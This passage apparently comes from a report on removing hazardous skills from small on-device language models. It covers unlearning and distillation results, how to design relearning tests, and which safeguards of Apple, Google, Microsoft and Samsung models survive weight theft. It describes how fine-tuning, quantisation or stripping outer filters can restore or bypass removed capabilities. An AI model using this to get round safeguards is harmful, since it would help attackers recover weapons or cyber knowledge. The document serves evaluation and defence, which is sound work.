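Damaging the model more makes the removed skill harder to recover, but the repair takes longer. For Korean, resistance to recovery rose roughly in line with the computation used, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ made a noticeable difference. For arithmetic, a noticeable difference required an $\alpha$ of about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires the developer to check all of it.

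Results were weaker on a realistic hazard. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, which is about the right size for a phone, using WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. The model relearned the hazardous knowledge more slowly than with unlearning alone, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods balanced resistance to relearning with general knowledge about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too briefly, on text equal to 0.015% of its original training data. A company with more computing power might do better, but this hasn't been shown.

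There is little follow-up evidence from 2026. *DUET* (2026) describes a related method, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher prompted to suppress a subject, in this case Harry Potter. An instruction to ignore the prompt raised the teacher's score on the subject from 4.5 to 37.6, close to its normal level, but raised the student's only from 6.0 to 7.3. This supports the idea of copying suppressed behaviour into the weights, but it doesn't confirm Lee and colleagues' main result, because resisting a prompt is much easier than resisting fine-tuning.

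Unlearning still works poorly when applied to a finished student with no distillation afterwards. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored best of eight in one comparison of forgetting and retained quality, but it still did worse after the researchers fine-tuned the model once on the forgotten material.

### The relearning test

All of these results depend on the same kind of evaluation. The tester fine-tunes the student on material about the removed subject and measures how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the skill. The result means little without two models for comparison. One still has the skill, and its score is the level the student must reach for the skill to count as restored. The other is a control that never had the skill, which is needed because any capable model can eventually learn a new subject.

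With $n$ for the amount of fine-tuning needed to reach the finish line, the useful figure is

$$D = \frac{n_{\text{student}}}{n_{\text{never trained}}}$$

Suppose the control needs 40 million tokens to learn the skill, an unlearned student 2 million, and a new student distilled from an unlearned teacher 32 million (invented numbers). Then $D$ is 0.05 for the unlearned student, which shows that the skill was still present, and 0.8 for the distilled one, which has little more of the skill than the control does. A value above 1 means that the student needs more tokens to learn the skill than a model never trained on the subject.

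The developer should also report $n$ in tokens, computing time and money, because a $D$ of 1 is not very reassuring if the control learns the skill in an afternoon.

Several mistakes can make a student look more resistant than it is:

- **The model is broken.** *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied a relearning attack to 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. RMU's version regained 27 percentage points on biology and cybersecurity questions. Some others regained little, but only because unlearning had wrecked their general abilities. The tester therefore has to check ordinary skills too.
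- **The comparison uses gains instead of final scores.** If one student rises from 30% to 45% and another from 40% to 48%, the second gained less but leaves the attacker with more. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by comparing models that start from nearly the same score, and by testing them on questions held out of the fine-tuning.
- **The fine-tuning is too gentle.** Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, and kept the attacker's best result at every stage. A single badly chosen rate could make any student look safe.
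- **The test material is too narrow.** *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that fine-tuning on the removed subject was a harsher test than fine-tuning on something unrelated, but also that the ranking of methods could reverse between the two.

Choosing that material takes some care because text that seems harmless can also restore a skill. In one case in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), questions about different people restored the removed knowledge when they kept the same format, while questions about the same people in a different format restored nothing. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning an unlearned model on biology also brought back some of its cybersecurity knowledge. A developer that has removed hazardous knowledge in two fields should therefore test each one after fine-tuning on the other.

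The tester also needs to check the compressed file that will ship, because quantisation (rounding the weights) can bring back unlearned content. *DurableUn* (2026) studies this effect, although mostly in simulated 4-bit models and with facts about invented authors. This recovery is a particular concern for phones because a developer may unlearn a skill at full precision, confirm that it has gone and only then round the weights.

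Even a careful test gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could recover, because someone may find a better attack later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still treats data curation, tamper-resistant training and realistic tests of tampering as unsolved.

### Why cyber skill is harder to remove

Hazardous biology is a fairly distinct body of facts, and a feature that summarises messages works without it. Cyber skill overlaps much more with ordinary programming. A programmer who knows how to avoid writing past the end of a block of memory also knows what to look for in someone else's faulty code. Removing articles about attacks from the training data would reduce what the student can recall, but the student could still learn to spot flaws from the millions of bug fixes that programmers publish.

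Studies of a related problem, making a model forget particular pieces of code, show how easily removal goes wrong. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) reports that existing methods made models forget the code but often left them significantly less useful. *UNBIND* (2026) warns that a model may stop reproducing the unwanted code only because it has become worse at programming.

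A developer can check for this by testing ordinary programming alongside the hazardous skill. Suppose unlearning cuts a student's score on finding flaws from 40% to 20%, and its score on routine programming from 50% to 26%. Both scores have roughly halved, so the developer has mostly removed programming ability rather than a separate skill in attacking software.

UNBIND adjusts the model's internal activity while the model runs, without changing the weights. This may work well on a server, but someone who has extracted the weights could run them without the adjustment.

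Some evidence suggests that more selective removal is possible. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports greatly reducing a model's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with minimal effect on MMLU and on harmless computing questions. But the WMDP questions measure only recall, so the developer would have to repeat all three kinds of cyber test after removal, and again after relearning.

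If the product doesn't need to write code, the developer can remove programming ability altogether. *Reveal and Release* (2025) describes a model that, after unlearning, scored zero on a demanding programming test but could still solve school mathematics problems. The test was run before anyone tried to restore the skill, so it doesn't show that the removal would last. Leaving most code out of the pretraining text should be more durable, but the student might then reason less well in other subjects, which the developer would need to measure.

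If the product must write code, none of the methods in these studies dependably removes the model's ability to attack software. The decision then depends on how much more the model would help attackers than public models already do, and on product-level limits such as keeping the feature on a server.

### Matching the hazard to the method

In the table below, "relearns like the control" means that $D$ is close to or above 1 in the strongest test the developer can run on the quantised file.

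| Hazard | What to do | Evidence required before shipping |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist biology or chemistry facts, before training starts | Filter the pretraining text and the teacher's answers | Near-guessing scores with the options hidden; relearns like the control; ordinary science intact |
| The same facts, found in a finished student | Retrain on filtered text, or distil an unlearned teacher into a student that starts from random weights | As above, plus records showing that no weights came from a model with the skill |
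| A skill that appears only after distillation | Go back to the version before distillation and filter the teacher's answers, and its probabilities if the student uses them | No better than a control trained without the teacher, before and after fine-tuning |
| Ability to use hazardous documents that the attacker supplies | No method tested here removes it reliably; use refusals for ordinary users and a server if the gain is too large | No meaningful gain over a public model with the same documents |
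| Cyber skill in a product that doesn't write code | Leave most code and security text out of pretraining | Low scores on recall, flaw-finding and long attacks; relearns like the control; language and reasoning intact |
| Cyber skill in a product that must write code | Filter text about attacks, but don't count on it to remove the skill | Marginal gain below the preset limit in all three cyber tests; otherwise keep the feature on a server |
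| Willingness to help with harmful requests | Refusal training, for ordinary users only | Low compliance as shipped; a separate hazard test with refusals removed |
| Confidential passages | Remove them before distillation | No reproduction when the test supplies the opening words |

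## How Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung limit what they ship

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung all put small language models on customers' devices and keep larger ones on servers. They have published a fair amount about how the small models save memory and protect privacy, but much less about what those models learned from their teachers or whether anyone tested them for dangerous skills.

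### Apple

Apple's on-device models for 2026 are Apple Foundation Model (AFM) 3 Core, with 3 billion parameters, and AFM 3 Core Advanced, with 20 billion. According to Krause's *Apple Foundation Modelle*, Apple's strongest local models need at least an iPhone 17 Pro, or one of certain iPads and Macs.

Core Advanced takes up far more storage than memory. For each prompt, part of the model picks a set of experts, and the device copies only those from flash storage into memory. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, observed this on a MacBook Pro without opening any model files. Shortly after a long request, the model and its safety models together used 2.0 GiB of memory, while an open model of the same class used about 15 GiB. The file in flash storage was 4.95 GB, or about 2 bits for each of the 20 billion parameters.

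Apple executives have said more about the teacher than Apple's research post on the models does. The post describes the models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and lists synthetic data among the training sources, but mentions neither Gemini nor distillation. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Subramanya mentioned both in June 2026, when he called the models "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* offers only a guess that Gemini distillation was used for Core Advanced in particular. Gemini clearly helped to teach the AFM 3 family, but nobody outside the two companies knows how much each on-device model learned from it.

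Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, also told reporters that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its customers, according to MacRumors. He seems to have meant the models that run when someone uses Siri. If so, a Gemini model that Google's customers use could still have been their teacher.

Simon found one measurable trace of Google in Core Advanced, which splits text with the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3. Apple's 2025 models had a vocabulary of 150,000. Gemma 4 uses Gemini's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of about the same size. Sharing a vocabulary would have made it easier for Apple to match Gemini's probabilities, but the tokenizer is public, so its use doesn't prove that Apple did so.

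Apple also says in its post that all the AFM 3 models "shared a common initial foundation" before specialising, which could mean shared weights or only a shared training recipe. If it means weights, an extracted on-device model may resemble Apple's server models more closely than it resembles Gemini, and Apple should check what someone could learn from the file about both the server models and Gemini.

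Apple's terms for using Gemini are mostly secret. Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026) describes a multi-year partnership whose full value neither company has disclosed. The often-quoted figure of $5 billion is an estimate by Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management. For a safety review, the price matters less than what Apple received. Public accounts of the deal don't show whether Apple received only Gemini's text or also its output probabilities, which Gemini models they came from, or which subjects they covered.

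The teacher may also vary by country. Reuters' *Apple 'trains' its own AI model for China market* (2026) cites three unnamed people as saying that Apple had trained a separate model for China with Alibaba's support. Apple and Alibaba didn't respond to Reuters, and the article doesn't establish whether the model runs on phones or whether Apple distilled it from one of Alibaba's. If it ships on devices, it needs its own tests, because results for the Gemini-taught models would not apply.

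Apple promised a technical report on the AFM 3 models, with updated evaluations and benchmarks, for later in the summer of 2026, but it had not appeared by early November. In late October, Simon was compiling a model card for Core Advanced from his own measurements because Apple had not published one. Apple's latest full report, the *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025*, covers the previous generation.

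Core Advanced powers Siri's expressive voices and more accurate dictation. Apple's *Foundation Models*, the guide to its developer framework, lists tasks for on-device models, including summarising, extracting names and other details, understanding text and images, and writing dialogue for games. Simon adds that Apple tells developers to avoid basic maths, code and logical reasoning. This advice is about reliability and doesn't prevent users from asking for these things. Core Advanced came last when Simon gave it and three other models the same 20 maths problems, but that doesn't show it has no mathematical skill. Apple's advice against using the model for code is equally weak evidence about its cyber skill.

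Apple points developers who need stronger reasoning or longer inputs to Private Cloud Compute, its privacy-protected server system, or to another company's server model. Apple's most capable server model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and tasks that require several software tools. Simon reports that the app itself has to choose the server model.

Apple restricts developers' access to its servers more than to the model on the device. In *I did well on iOS a decade ago*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer explains that use of the on-device model has no limit, while apps must meet certain criteria to use Private Cloud Compute. Apple can exclude an app with more than 2 million first-time downloads. This cap looks like a way to control costs, not a judgement about which model is more dangerous.

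Apple builds safeguards into the weights by further training its models, in several languages, to follow its safety rules. It also uses separate guardrail models for different languages. On the Mac, Simon found two safety models with 300 million parameters each, apparently a text classifier and an image guard. They run in a different process from Core Advanced and take up 0.7 of the 2.0 GiB of memory. The system log also contained a reference to a list of forbidden output tokens.

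Developers can switch off some of the outer checks. An Apple employee writes in another forum thread, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, that turning off the guardrails is appropriate in some cases, but that the model may still refuse. A contract clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* requires developers to maintain "reasonable guardrails" of their own.

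Apple reports that people tried to defeat its safeguards and that native speakers refined these tests in each supported region. It gives no results from the tests and no scores for biological, chemical or cyber skill. Its published evaluations mostly measure people's preferences. For example, graders preferred AFM 3 Core to its 2025 predecessor on 45.6% of text prompts and the predecessor on 23.3%. Such figures can't be used to calculate a retention ratio.

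### Google

Google's first on-device Gemini models were two versions of Gemini Nano, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. Google said in its December 2023 report on Gemini that it had distilled both from larger Gemini models and quantised them to 4 bits. Later versions can read images as well as text. Gemini Nano 4 is based on Gemma 4, and the best public description of it is Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 technical report.

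That report doesn't name a teacher, though Gemma 4's small models probably had one. Google is therefore publishing more of its on-device models than before but is less specific about their source.

Gemma 4 E2B, the smaller of Nano 4's two bases, needs 4.6 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight and 0.8 GB in the phone version, which mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights. These figures leave out E2B's large lookup tables, since the 2.3 billion parameters outside the tables account for the full 4.6 GB at 2 bytes each. As with Apple's Core Advanced, memory use understates how much someone could copy.

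Google's task-specific interfaces limit how apps use Gemini Nano. Android developers can call ready-made functions that summarise, proofread or rewrite text, or describe images, and Google trains a small adapter for each function. Chrome has similar functions for websites, including a summariser and writing tools, though its translator uses separate specialised models. An app that only calls the summariser can't easily hold a long conversation about something else. But Google has also built a general prompt interface for Chrome and Android that lets developers write their own requests.

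On Android, Google also limits how much each app can use the model and blocks requests from apps running in the background. These rules mainly save battery and keep one app from monopolising the processor, but they also slow down misuse. Developers send harder requests to the larger Gemini models on Google's servers.

Google DeepMind builds some of Gemma 4's safeguards into its training data. For the main training run, it filtered out test questions and tried to reduce unsafe answers and the recitation of training text. During later fine-tuning, it removed examples that contained certain personal information, unsafe or toxic answers, or a model misidentifying itself. Removing the misidentifications takes away an unreliable clue that outsiders might have used to guess the teacher.

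Google DeepMind doesn't say which subjects it filtered or how much text it removed. "Unsafe" could include detailed virology, or only abusive language and similar material. A reviewer would need to know which, because filtering worked much better against specialist knowledge than against toxic behaviour in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments.

The strongest safety claim for Gemma 4 is that it "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". Google DeepMind ran these tests without safety filters and reports few violations of its policies at every model size. A thief would have the model without AICore's filters, so these tests are closer to that situation than tests run through AICore would be. But a model that knew a great deal about weapons would still get a perfect score if it refused every dangerous request.

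The policies cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Dangerous content includes instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm, so the tests may have included questions about weapons. Google DeepMind also says it followed its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from advanced models. However, the report has no scores for hazardous biology, chemistry or cyber tasks, no results for models with their refusals removed, and no tests after hostile fine-tuning. Even complete results for Gemma 4 would not cover the adapters and other changes in Nano 4.

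### Microsoft

In May 2024, Microsoft announced Phi Silica, a 3.3-billion-parameter model for Copilot+ PCs (Windows computers with a dedicated AI processor). It later described Phi Silica as a derivative of Phi-3.5-mini, an open-weight model with 3.8 billion parameters. Microsoft can compare Phi Silica with Phi-3.5-mini to measure what extraction would add beyond the open model, as with Gemini Nano 4.

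Microsoft trained the Phi-3 family on heavily filtered web text and on text generated by other language models, which were in effect its teachers. The filtering was meant to leave more room for reasoning in a small model. In its 2024 report on Phi-3, Microsoft gives the example of a football result, which might be useful training data for a large model but which Microsoft would leave out for a small one. This kind of filtering can reduce what a small model knows without making it safer.

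A second model, Mu, has only 330 million parameters. Microsoft introduced it in June 2025 to help people change Windows settings by describing what they want. Microsoft distilled Mu from its Phi models, then fine-tuned it on 3.6 million example requests about settings. It chose Mu because a larger Phi model was accurate enough for the job but too slow. A model this small and specialised is unlikely to be much use to an attacker, but that still needs to be tested.

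Phi Silica rewrites and summarises text in Word, Outlook and parts of Windows, and other developers can use it in their own apps. Microsoft's general Copilot assistant mainly uses larger models that run on servers.

Microsoft trained the Phi-3 models to refuse harmful requests, and Windows adds a moderation layer that checks the text going into and out of Phi Silica for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Developers can adjust how strict this layer is. It has no separate category for weapons science or hacking. Microsoft's published safety results for Phi-3 cover harmful answers, unsupported claims and attempts to get around refusals. They don't measure Phi Silica's knowledge of hazardous biology or chemistry.

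### Samsung

A Galaxy phone may carry models from both Samsung and Google. Samsung introduced its Gauss models in November 2023. A year later it announced Gauss2 in three sizes, Compact, Balanced and Supreme, with Compact intended for devices with limited computing power. Samsung did not give parameter counts or name a teacher model in the announcement.

Samsung's Galaxy S24, launched in January 2024, used Gemini Nano on the phone and Google's larger Gemini Pro on servers. Gemini Pro handled summaries in Samsung's notes, voice recorder and keyboard apps, while features such as live translation of phone calls could run on the phone. Samsung also offers a setting, which it presents as a privacy choice, that keeps processing on the device but turns off any features that need a server.

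A Galaxy phone relies on the same Android protections for Gemini Nano as a Google phone. Samsung's announcements give much less detail about safeguards for Gauss and include no results from tests of hazardous skills. Anyone reviewing a Galaxy phone would therefore have to find out which model handles each feature, then test Gauss and Gemini Nano separately.

### Which limits survive if someone copies the weights

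Copying a model does not copy the restrictions around it. These include Apple's guardrail models and list of forbidden tokens, Windows' moderation layer, AICore's filters, Chrome's narrow functions, Android's limits on use, and the permissions that stop an app from accessing other apps' data. Apple's terms for Apple Intelligence also set usage limits and age restrictions, but a thief can ignore them.

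According to Simon, Apple stopped letting developers supply their own adapters in its 2026 operating systems but kept using adapters for its own features. Someone with the weights could also avoid this restriction and train any adapter they liked.

Refusals are in the weights, so the copy keeps them until someone fine-tunes them away.

An attacker can't so easily remove the limits set by a model's size and precision. The model also lacks any text the developer filtered out before training, and it still can't do long, difficult tasks it never learned. Further training can fill some of these gaps, but the attacker has to find the material and do the training.

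Apple's framework lets an app give the on-device model a tool for searching a local or online database, so the app can supply facts the model lacks even without theft.

Some attackers may not need the weights. Simon notes that any script on a suitable Mac can send requests to Apple's model, although the limits outside the weights still apply.

### Safety was often not the reason

Many of the limits that would survive theft exist because phones and PCs have little memory or because customers don't like waiting.

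| Choice | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Apple keeps most of Core Advanced in flash storage | Memory |
| Apple advises against maths and code on the device | Reliability |
| Apple sends complex requests to a server | Stronger reasoning and longer inputs |
| Apple adds guardrail models | Safety |
| Apple drops adapters from developers | None given; Simon suspects that updates would have broken them |
| Google DeepMind quantises Gemma 4 for phones | Memory and speed |
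| Google DeepMind filters Gemma 4's training data | Fair benchmarks, privacy, quality and safety |
| Google blocks background use of Gemini Nano | Battery life and fair use of the processor |
| Microsoft leaves some facts out of Phi-3's training text | Room for reasoning |
| Microsoft uses Mu instead of a larger model | Speed |
| Samsung lets users keep processing on the phone | Privacy |

A small model is equally limited whether its developer kept it small to save memory or to prevent it from helping with weapons, but the reason affects how long the limit will last. In 2025 Apple's on-device model had about 3 billion parameters. A year later, keeping weights in flash storage let Apple ship one with 20 billion. By solving a memory problem, Apple also increased the number of parameters someone could copy by nearly seven times. A developer that relies on a model being too small to be dangerous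 should repeat its safety tests whenever the engineering improves.

Companies added most of the filters and refusal training for safety, to protect ordinary users. Filtering the training data is the only one of these choices that was made at least partly for safety and would also limit someone who stole the model. Google DeepMind hasn't said whether it removed any specialist weapons knowledge.

### What the companies have and haven't disclosed

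A dash in the table below marks something that the public descriptions above don't mention, though the company may have done it. For example, Apple and Google may have tested their models for weapons knowledge and kept the results private, but outsiders can't base decisions on results they haven't seen.

| | Apple | Google | Microsoft | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-device models | AFM 3 Core; AFM 3 Core Advanced | Gemini Nano 4 Fast and Full | Phi Silica; Mu | Gauss2 Compact; also Gemini Nano |
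| Parameters | 3 billion; 20 billion (1 to 4 billion active) | Bases have 2.3 and 4.5 billion effective (about 5 and 8 billion in total) | 3.3 billion; 330 million | – for Gauss |
| Teacher | Gemini, exact models – | Larger Gemini models for the first Nano; – for Nano 4 | Phi models for Mu; – for Phi Silica | – for Gauss |
| Learned from text or probabilities | – | – | Text for the Phi-3 family; – for Mu | – |
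| Public base model | – | Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | Phi-3.5-mini for Phi Silica | – for Gauss |
| Intended tasks | Voices, dictation, summaries, text and image understanding | Summaries, proofreading, rewriting, image descriptions | Rewriting and summaries; Windows settings | Gauss –; some phone features, such as call translation, run locally |
| Sent to a server | Complex reasoning, long inputs, multi-step tool use | Harder requests | Most general Copilot requests | Summaries in several apps (Galaxy S24) |
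| Safeguards in the weights | Safety training | Filtered data and safety training | Safety training for Phi-3; – for Mu | – for Gauss |
| Safeguards outside the weights | Guardrail models, forbidden tokens | AICore filters, task-specific functions, usage limits | Moderation of inputs and outputs | Android protections for Nano; – for Gauss |
| Weapons subjects filtered from training data | – | – | – | – |
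| General ability scores | Human preferences only | Gemma 4 benchmarks; – for Nano 4 | Phi-3 benchmarks; – for the shipped Phi Silica file | – |
| Biology, chemistry and cyber scores for the shipped model | – | – | – | – |
| Hazard tests after hostile fine-tuning | – | – | – | – |
| Comparison with a control trained without the teacher | – | – | – | – |
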